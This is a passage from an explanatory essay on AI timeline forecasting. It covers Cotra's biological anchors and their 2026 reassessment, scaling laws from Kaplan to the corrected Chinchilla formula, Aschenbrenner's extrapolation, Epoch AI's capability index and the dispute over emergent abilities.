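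Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that much of this criticism was of assumptions Cotra hadn't made, such as that developers would imitate a brain or rerun evolution. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that the method sets limits on the date. If brute trial and error with a brain-sized model would work by some year, then AI will probably arrive by then, and any cleverer approach would only bring it forward. Yudkowsky's expectation of better methods is compatible with such a limit, but it does count against treating 2052 as the most likely date, as many people did.

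Others accepted the framework but used different numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in *AI Timelines* that he centred his estimate of the training requirement a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra did. He had become less enthusiastic about the comparison with the brain, and thought that a lot of training on short tasks with a little on long ones would work. A comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives a biological reason for a lower figure. Developers can train a smaller model on more text, but an animal can get twice as much experience only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast. Evolution may therefore have made brains larger than they would need to be if data were easier to get.

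*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that she had spent most of her time on the training requirement and relatively little on prices, spending and algorithms. Those three factors turned out to matter more than the assumptions about worms used to estimate that requirement.

### The reassessments of 2026

Alexander returned to the subject in early 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. By then a median forecast in the 2050s seemed to him about twenty years too late, and he looked for the error in the calculation. He concluded that the framework had held up but that Cotra had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. He found that AI had improved mainly because companies used more compute, as she expected, and that her estimates of spending and prices had been fairly close.

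He relied on an analysis by John Crox, who had compared forecasts with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI estimated 200%, which means that the same amount of compute could do three times as much each year. Forecasters multiply this gain by the growth in actual compute to get growth in "effective compute". The result was 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra had expected. That is 1.03 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.56, close to the two rates in the simplified example.

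Cotra based her figure mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that matching the performance of AlexNet, the image-recognition system that Sutskever co-authored, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which meant the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could measure and improve image recognition directly but had no such test for a system that didn't exist yet. Her caution explains only part of the error, because even a halving every 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year, far below 200%. Alexander thinks the larger mistake was to use an old and easy task, on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements. Cotra had warned that she had researched this part of her model least.

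Tom Davidson published a version of the model in 2023 that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten reports that this "matches the current vibes", and counts the match in the method's favour. But the match shows only that the corrected model agrees with current forecasts, which may also be wrong. No one can check the estimated requirement until somebody builds the system.

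The growth rates allow a partial check on the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, which has a median of 10^28 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from then on, it reached about 10^29 FLOP in 2026, more than that median. The world economy is not growing at 30% a year, so the lifetime anchor now looks too low, as Cotra suspected. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would pass the short-horizon anchor in 2028 and the medium-horizon anchor in about 2031.

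Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor already ruled out, because models can do tasks that take people hours and still haven't transformed the economy. He seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. Cotra's is the length of experience a model needs in training, whereas METR, whose measurements he cites, records the length of task a trained model can complete. If anything, a model that learned mostly from short pieces of text and can now work for hours is evidence that short-horizon training can achieve more than Cotra assumed.

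Critics of Alexander's retrospective argue that estimating how much compute AGI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra had no sound way of doing it. Averaging several estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of the right quantity, but not when they have no connection to it. Nematodes account for most of the computing in the evolution anchor, and it is hard to see why the number of worms should affect how much compute it takes to train an AI system. Alexander replies that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, so using only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the result. To the critics, this means the forecast depends on one guess about one anchor. Alexander concedes that Cotra may have been lucky in her choice.

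The critics also say that progress since 2024 owes a lot to letting models compute for longer before they answer, which Cotra's measure of training compute doesn't include. Some of their readers doubt that this changes much, because the extra running time soon costs more than hiring a person.

Later forecasters have kept part of the method. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, still forecasts the growth of effective compute, but it bases its threshold on METR's measurements of what models can do instead of on the brain. The threshold is for an automated coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR's measurements are at least of AI systems, but the forecaster still has to decide how long a task an automated coder must handle.

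### One threshold for every ability

Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra each looked for a single amount of computing at which a machine could have all of human intelligence, or enough of it to transform the economy. This is reasonable if general intelligence arrives all at once in a large enough system, but Moravec's own figures suggest that different abilities have different thresholds. He estimated that a machine needed 1 MIPS to follow a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road and 10,000 MIPS to find objects in clutter. Deep Blue used the equivalent of 3 million MIPS to play chess. He rated people's ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, so machines had surpassed them at it decades earlier. Forecasters can therefore learn little from the brain's total about the order in which machines will acquire the remaining abilities.

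Cotra allowed for some of this. She thought models with short horizons could probably automate more than 5% of the work people do, in areas such as customer service and routine programming, without being transformative. To meet her threshold for transformative AI, a model also had to be able to learn new jobs efficiently.

However, effective compute puts all progress on one scale, and like an average test score, it can hide abilities that improve slowly. Cotra noted that a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She assumed slower algorithmic progress to allow for this, but language models then improved much faster than image recognition had. Astral Codex Ten reports that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold depending on whether the task is easy or hard. A forecaster who now uses the rate for language models to predict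 when AGI will arrive risks overlooking abilities that have improved more slowly, which may include learning a job over several months.

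## Scaling laws and the forecasts built on them

Compute is a useful yardstick for forecasters only if more of it reliably produces better systems. Much of the evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to training experiments to describe how a model's loss falls as its size, data or compute grows. People who forecast AGI from these laws usually rely on three claims:

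- Loss falls predictably as developers scale up training.
- Models with lower loss have more useful abilities.
- Enough scaling produces general intelligence.

Scaling laws cover only the fall in loss. The claims about useful abilities and general intelligence need separate evidence.

### Early measurements and the bitter lesson

At the Chinese technology company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested systems for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They divided each training set into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, looked for the best model for each portion, and measured its errors on new examples. In all four areas the error followed a power law:

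error = a × (amount of training data)^−β

Under a power law, every doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor. Progress was therefore predictable in each case, but its rate varied widely. The exponent β was about 0.30 for speech but only 0.13 for translation, so halving the error took ten times as much data in speech and more than 200 times as much in translation. The exponent also depended on the score. For image classification, β was 0.49 when the right label only had to be among a model's first five guesses, and 0.31 when only the first guess counted.

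Better network designs lowered the error without making the curve steeper. Hestness and colleagues called larger datasets and more computing power a "lower-risk complement" to the search for new designs, which often depended on "unreliable epiphany". Eight years later, Sutskever said companies liked pre-training for much the same reason.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the history of AI shows that general methods that take advantage of computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, so they build human knowledge into their systems. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a simpler method that can use more of it usually works better. In Sutton's chess example, researchers who had tried to capture human understanding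 of the game were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by massive search.

People often cite Sutton's essay in support of larger language models, but he was recommending a kind of method and did not claim that any particular method would reach general intelligence. In 2025 he said that language models might turn out to be another example of what he had warned against, because they depend so heavily on knowledge that people have written down.

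### The first scaling laws for language models

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, a 2019 paper, predicted a model's error from its size and the amount of data together. A few months later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) presented the laws that OpenAI and its competitors came to rely on. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, guided the project, and Sutskever commented on drafts.

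The team trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. (A token is a word or part of a word.) When they chose the best model size for each amount of compute, the loss followed a simple rule:

loss = (constant ÷ compute)^0.05

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Models with the same number of parameters reached almost the same loss whether they had many narrow layers or a few wide ones.

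Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training data. The loss on this text was higher by a roughly constant amount, and it fell as the loss on text like the training data fell. This is good evidence for the belief that pre-training improves everything at once, but only where "everything" means predicting different kinds of text. The paper left open whether lower loss would bring "improvement on relevant language tasks".

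The trend also had to end somewhere, because nobody can predict every word a person will write. Kaplan and colleagues found that two of their formulas would contradict each other at about 10^24 FLOP of training compute, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one had to fail by that point. This was far more compute than they had used to train any model. Two years later DeepMind trained a model with more than half that amount, and by then it had found a mistake in the advice that developers had taken from the laws.

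### The Chinchilla formula

According to Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and other companies built even larger models with about the same amount of text.

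In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally reduce it gradually so that the model settles by the end of training. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for all its models and measured the loss partway through, before the learning rate had come down. Training on less text therefore looked less effective than it was, which made extra text seem less valuable than extra parameters.

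Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E = 1.69 is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because people's writing is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, is the extra loss from having a model of limited size.
- B/D^β, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

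DeepMind tested its advice to increase model size and training data in equal proportion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with 100 times Chinchilla's compute could increase both tenfold.

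| | Chinchilla | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Unpredictability of text | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

The total loss falls by only 6%, but the part that developers can reduce halves, from 0.25 to 0.12. A loss of 1.94 is like giving the correct next token a 14% chance each time, and a loss of 1.81 is like giving it 16%. Even a perfect predictor would reach only about 18%. These figures make it easy to understand why Sutskever doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, though they measure how well a model predicts text, not what it can do with that ability.

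The constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them poorly. Its margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is:

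loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for a model trained with 100 times the compute. Its estimate of the unavoidable loss is 0.13 higher than the original formula's. That difference is larger than the reduction in loss that either formula predicts from using 100 times the compute. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) criticises another part of the procedure, the choice of starting values for the fit, as "entirely heuristic".

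The corrected formula still supports the practical advice to use about 20 training tokens per parameter, the same ratio that Hoffmann's two other methods give. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work that found this result robust. The range of plausible ratios widens with scale, however, and for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could only place the best ratio between 4 and 40.

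### What lower loss is worth

Chinchilla and Gopher took the same amount of compute to train, so comparing them is a simple test of whether lower loss makes a model more useful. Hoffmann's original formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher averaged 60.0%. Chinchilla's score was already higher than the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected from the best model in June 2023, more than a year later.

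Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and the same in two. It did worse in college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and moral scenarios. Lower loss came with higher scores on most tests, but a forecaster could not have calculated any of those scores from the formula. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* makes the same point about its projections for successors to GPT-3. It had to extend the trend on each benchmark separately, because a trend in predicting text doesn't translate directly into a trend in anything else.

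Average loss can also hide progress in the abilities that people care about most. Suppose one token in every thousand depends on difficult reasoning, such as the answer at the end of a long calculation. If a model's loss on those tokens drops from 3 to 1, that alone lowers its average loss by just 0.002. A major advance in reasoning might therefore reduce average loss much less than learning more names and phrases would.

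### The scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, though nobody had trained it specifically to do so. Many researchers were unimpressed by its benchmark scores, but the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen thought they had missed why the model mattered. Branwen (2020) argued in *The scaling hypothesis* that neural networks generalise better and gain new abilities as they absorb more data and compute.

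His reason for expecting this to lead to general intelligence runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that predicts text starts with the easiest patterns, such as common letters, spelling and grammar.
2. Once it has learned these, its remaining mistakes are mostly in places where the next word depends on meaning, such as whether a character in a story could know a secret.
3. To keep lowering its loss, the model has to learn facts about the world and ways of reasoning about them.
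4. People have written about nearly everything they think about, so a good enough predictor would need nearly every kind of human reasoning.
5. Larger models keep lowering their loss, so scale will eventually produce all of this.

This is a good argument that text contains much of what a general intelligence would need to learn. It is less convincing about how much training a model would need to learn it. The hardest reasoning may affect so few tokens that a model would learn it only after an impractical amount of training, and scaling laws don't separate those tokens from the rest. The argument also assumes that whatever people do is visible in what they write, but a surgeon's notes, for example, leave out much of the skill she used in the operation.

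Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, concluded that the hypothesis "holds up". A sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, had predicted that larger models would have impressive uses but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and that their abstract reasoning would achieve little. That now looks badly wrong, given how well recent models do at mathematics. But developers got those results by adding a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the results are not clear evidence that larger pre-training runs alone would have been enough.

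Amodei had reached a similar view to Branwen's before GPT-3. In an internal OpenAI document from around 2017, he proposed that clever new techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, and he called this the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. The ingredients include the amount of compute, the quantity and variety of data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working at larger scale, such as predicting text or succeeding at tasks in reinforcement learning.

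Amodei's version is more robust than a bet on pre-training, because it could still be right if any one way of scaling stopped working. It is also harder to test, because if pre-training stalled and another training method worked, he could count the new method as another objective for the same blob of compute. Nobody has shown that continual learning needs a new idea, which would require showing that no amount of ordinary training on long tasks can produce it.

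In the self-published *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) accepts the scaling curves but compares scale to "a very long pier" that extends our reach without crossing the gap to general intelligence. To cross it, he argues, a system must cover many tasks, adapt to new ones without human tuning, and change its own structure to suit a problem. He thinks scale has achieved the first, made some progress on the second and made almost none on the third. The need for human tuning is a limitation if the goal is a machine that learns a job by itself. The demand for structural change is harder to justify, since people learn new jobs with the same kind of brain.

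### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the scaling hypothesis into a date in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay of June 2024. He compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. He then counted the growth in effective compute that separated them and extended it:

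1. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, more compute and better algorithms together added between 4.5 and 6 orders of magnitude.
2. At recent rates, they would add another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5.
3. An increase of the same size should bring an improvement of the same size, from a high-school student to something like a qualified researcher.
4. Developers would also remove handicaps that had kept models from using the abilities they already had, such as the lack of long-term memory and of access to a computer.

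In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner concluded that AGI, by which he meant a model that could do the work of an AI researcher, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He also warned that spending could not keep growing so fast for long, so if AGI did not arrive by the early 2030s, it might take much longer.

The third step goes beyond the scaling laws. On Hoffmann's original formula, five orders of magnitude of growth leading up to Chinchilla would lower the loss from 3.10 to 1.94, while another five would lower it only to 1.73. The first improvement is almost six times as large as the second, but each removes the same share, about five-sixths, of the remaining avoidable loss (the part above the formula's minimum). The formula doesn't establish which comparison matters for ability, so it gives no reason to expect another jump in ability of the same size.

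School grades don't help much either. Aschenbrenner relied partly on exam results, and GPT-4 did well on many high-school exams. But a student who passes an exam can usually also remember last week's lesson and get better at a summer job. Sutskever's fifteen-year-old is about the same age as Aschenbrenner's high-school student but is nearly the opposite kind of learner, one who knows little and can learn a great deal.

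Aschenbrenner and Sutskever also disagree about what current models lack. Aschenbrenner compared a model to a clever new employee in the first few minutes on the job, and expected developers to fix this by giving models more context and more time to think. Sutskever considers poor generalisation a fundamental problem. If he is right, the date of general intelligence depends on a discovery that nobody can predict by counting orders of magnitude.

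### From loss to a bound on compute

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later helped correct Hoffmann's formula, proposed a more careful way of using it. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the direct approach, estimates how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing people couldn't distinguish from human work. A model that could write scientific papers that experts found as convincing as real ones could presumably do much of a scientist's job.

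Avoidable loss connects a model's loss to how well it imitates human writing. It measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a person, not the model, wrote the text. A judge who starts with no opinion needs total evidence of ln(99), or about 4.6, to be 99% sure. Chinchilla's avoidable loss is 0.25 per token under the original formula, so the judge needs about 19 tokens. For a model trained with 100 times the compute, the judge needs about 37.

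Real people are much worse judges than an ideal judge. If they need 50 times as much text, and the model has to fool them for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, the avoidable loss must fall to 50 × 4.6 ÷ 10,000, or 0.023. This takes about 5 × 10^30 FLOP if model size and training text grow equally.

That answer is very sensitive to the assumptions. If people were ideal judges, the requirement would be about 10^42 FLOP. If they need 50 times as much text as an ideal judge and the forecaster uses the corrected constants, it drops to about 3 × 10^28. These figures span nearly the whole range of Cotra's biological anchors, from a single lifetime to all of evolution. Forecasters then have to estimate, as Cotra did, how soon anyone could afford the training run.

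Barnett and Besiroglu intended the result as an upper bound, because a model could do useful science in a style easily recognized as a machine's, and better training methods could reduce the compute needed. But even this bound depends on average text, in which difficult reasoning may be too rare to affect the loss much. The approach also does not cover physical work, or whether a model could learn from six months in a laboratory.

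### The supply of text

All these extrapolations assume that developers can keep finding more text, though Sutskever told Patel that "the data is very clearly finite." Hoffmann's advice implies about 21 trillion tokens for a model with 1 trillion parameters and about 216 trillion for one with 10 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that if trends continued, at some point between 2026 and 2032 developers would be training on roughly all the public text that people have written.

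The formula suggests that if developers had only 14 trillion tokens and used each once, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.78, compared with 1.81 for the model with 700 billion parameters. Nearly all the remaining avoidable loss would come from the shortage of text, and more chips would barely reduce it.

Developers may run out of text sooner because they often use far more than the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that the recommended ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may prefer to spend more on training a small model, since it will be cheaper to run.

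Developers can stretch the supply of text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as using new text, but that further repetition helps less and less. Villalobos and colleagues suggest having models generate text, transferring what models learn from other kinds of data, and finding methods that learn more from each token. Generated text is most promising in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Legal advice and management decisions are much harder to check, so progress that depends on generated text may be more uneven across subjects than progress from training on all kinds of human writing. Aschenbrenner knew about the shortage and expected the leading companies to overcome it, but the scaling laws he was extending came from experiments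 on text that people had written.

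## Whether pre-training improves every ability at once

Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, but Sutskever's second premise covers everything a model can do. He told Patel that with more pre-training, a model "gets better at everything, more or less uniformly". "Uniformly" could mean that all abilities improve together, improve at the same rate, or reach the same level. The rates matter most to a forecaster who extends a single trend.

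### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Until about 2019, developers usually taught a language system each task separately, with thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues, including Sutskever, called the resulting systems "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". GPT-2 was their attempt at a generalist.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the 2019 paper on GPT-2, suggested that a model could pick up many tasks just by predicting web pages, because people demonstrate tasks when they write. One page in the training data quotes the French sentence "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and then gives the English in brackets. A model that learns to predict the words in the brackets has learned a little translation. In principle, a perfect predictor of text could do every task that the text demonstrates, since the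 answers are part of the text. But we can't tell from this argument which tasks an imperfect predictor will learn first, or how well.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text. Without any task-specific training, it beat the best published systems on seven of eight datasets that measure text prediction. OpenAI's *Better language models* reports that it outperformed models trained specifically on Wikipedia, news or books when tested on those same kinds of text, even though the team had removed Wikipedia articles from GPT-2's training data.

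On other tasks its level varied widely. The scores below use different scales, so each makes sense only beside its own comparison.

| Task | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 | People: 89 |
| Translating French into English | 11.5 | Best system that learned without paired translations: 33.5 |
| Translating English into French | 5 | Word-by-word substitution: slightly higher |
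| Answering factual questions from memory | 4.1% | Systems that look up the answer: 30–50% |
| Summarising news articles | 21.4 | Three sentences picked at random: 21.0 |

Pre-training uses all the available text, but that text covers some skills far more thoroughly than others, and the translation scores suggest that this is one reason for the differences. GPT-2's team had filtered out non-English pages, which left about 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000. The model was trained on far more English, and it translated into English much better than into French. Sutskever similarly told Patel that a model's mistake might come from something that happens to have less support in the pre-training data.

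Still, GPT-2's scores mostly rose with model size. The largest of the four models answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) continued the experiment with GPT-3. They gave each model an instruction, usually with some worked examples in its input, and never changed its parameters for the task. On the passage questions where GPT-2 had scored 55, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85 with several. On a trivia test it got 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several, which beat systems trained for the test that, like GPT-3, could not look anything up.

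The team also averaged accuracy over 42 benchmarks, and the average rose steadily from the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, to the largest, with 175 billion. This looked like generality because one training method had raised the average across so many tasks, and nobody had trained the models for any of them. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion about GPT-3, reports that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

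However, Brown and colleagues warned readers not to treat the 42-benchmark average as "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". GPT-3 still struggled with some reading comprehension tests and with judging whether one statement follows from another. Models trained specifically for SuperGLUE and SQuAD2, two well-known sets of language tests, beat it on both, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

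### The common factor in model scores

A rising average doesn't show whether models that do well on one test also do well on others. To find out, researchers compared many models with the methods psychologists had used to find *g*, the common factor in people's test scores.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. This was the first such study of language models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the ability to predict text), and concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic". With so few models, the statistical fit was poor, but a second method, better suited to small samples, gave nearly the same three factors.

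Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 pre-trained models that had not been fine-tuned. Their eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the scores that captures the most difference between models, then a second that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component was an average of all eight benchmarks, and the second mostly reflected mathematics and programming.

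The largest sample comes from Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They began with 3,862 models from a public website, removed near-copies, and analysed 591.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 82% (33%, 31% and 17% before rounding the total) |
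| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | One component: nearly 80%; three: about 97% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One factor: 66% |

The three-factor result conflicts less with the others than it seems to, because the same data can support a description with one broad ability or with three. The 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another, so a single weighted average of the scores must account for at least (1 + 26 × 0.56) ÷ 27, or about 58%, of the variance. The method Burnell and colleagues chose divides this common variance among three factors, which are themselves correlated.

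Models' scores on different tests are more closely related than people's. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, whose general factor typically explains 40–50% of the variance. They suggest several reasons, including that models don't get tired or distracted during a test. They also concede that their tests were less varied than a full set of human intelligence tests. Nine of the 12 used questions from a single collection, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. This limited variety probably matters a good deal, because if most of the tests are multiple-choice exams, a model that is good at such exams will do well on most of them.

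### Why a common factor need not be one ability

A company with a bigger budget trains a larger model on more text of nearly every kind, so its model may be better at both law and cooking even if nothing it learned about one helps with the other. Compute and data could therefore improve many abilities together without those abilities having a common source. Age has a similar effect in a primary school, where the taller children usually know more words because they are older and have read more.

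Ruan and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. Within each family of models (versions of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way), the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, which accounted for more than 90% of the variation. This is about the best support there is for Altman's formula that intelligence equals the log of resources, though the line differed between families. The rise also can't continue forever, because the component is an average of test scores and no score can exceed 100%.

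The number of parameters explains less. In the study by Ilić and Gignac, it had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor, accounting for about 29% of the variance. But the number of parameters is only one part of compute, and two models of the same size can learn from very different amounts of text. The result is therefore compatible with both explanations, shared resources and a shared ability. Ilić and Gignac think models may share an underlying efficiency in processing information, but they leave open whether the scores reflect intelligence or just what the models have learned.

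A better test is to compare models with similar resources. Two models in Burnell and colleagues' sample, GPT-3 and BLOOM, had 175 billion and 176 billion parameters and were trained on 300 billion and 366 billion tokens. Their reasoning scores were almost identical. On the researchers' standardised scale, GPT-3 was 0.8 ahead in comprehension and BLOOM was 0.9 ahead in predicting text. If both models had only one general ability, and more of it always helped, neither could be ahead in one area and behind in another. The estimates are rough, because they come from just 29 models, but the differences are large.

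Training after pre-training separated the abilities further. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) and to predict ordinary text worse (−0.50). Burnell and colleagues think this makes sense because such fine-tuning rewards useful answers instead of likely text.

The cause of the common factor matters more for forecasts than its size. If all abilities rise together because developers keep adding every kind of text, the correlation may weaken once developers start choosing which skills to train. Old scores would then be a poor guide to how evenly new models improve.

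### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters who want one number for AI progress face a practical problem as well as this theoretical one. Models reach the top of most benchmarks within a few years, or even months, so no single test covers the whole period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) solves this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

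The method gives each model one capability score and each benchmark one difficulty, and predicts every result with this formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- s is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

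A computer adjusts these numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap. For example, an old model that took only an easy test can be compared with a new model that took only a hard one if a third model took both. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

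Suppose a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, and three benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1.

| Benchmark difficulty | Score at capability 140 | Score at capability 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 95% | 98% |
| 140 | 50% | 73% |
| 180 | 2% | 5% |

The same gain in capability adds 23 points on one benchmark and only 3 on each of the other two. The formula assumes just one ability, but someone looking at the raw scores might conclude that the model had improved in one area and stalled in two. Uneven benchmark gains therefore don't by themselves show that the underlying progress is uneven.

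But because the index gives each model a single capability score, it can't represent a model that is ahead in mathematics and behind in office work, and such differences appear as errors in its predictions. In November 2025, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham looked for patterns in benchmark scores beyond general capability. The main one separated models that were unusually good at long tasks with software tools, but weaker at vision and mathematics, from models with the opposite profile. He called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at one end. The pattern most likely exists because companies train their models for different things, which again suggests that a model's profile depends on its developer's choices.

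Ho and colleagues make no assumption about how capability grows with time or compute, so they can use their scale to measure the speed of progress and detect sudden accelerations. What the scale measures still depends on which tests exist. If most new benchmarks were about programming and mathematics, a company could greatly raise its score with a model that was no better at managing people.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

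In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, described "emergent abilities", which larger models have but smaller ones lack, and which could not be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3's accuracy at adding three-digit numbers stayed close to zero in the smaller versions, then jumped at about 13 billion parameters. They collected dozens of similar cases. If abilities do appear like this, each at its own scale, then "more or less uniformly" is a poor description of how pre-training improves them.

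Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps mostly came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and the model earns a mark only if all five are right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

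If answers with several digits count only when every digit is right, a model that improves steadily from 50% to 90% on single digits will seem to go from nearly useless to fairly good. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the sudden improvement in arithmetic became smooth. On BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The team also deliberately produced similar jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

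Too few data points can have the same effect. A family of openly available models usually comes in three to five sizes, so a gradual rise between two of them looks like a step. Ruan and colleagues filled in the gaps by combining data from many families. Several supposedly emergent abilities then followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and they could predict the upper part of the curve from models weaker than Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2023.

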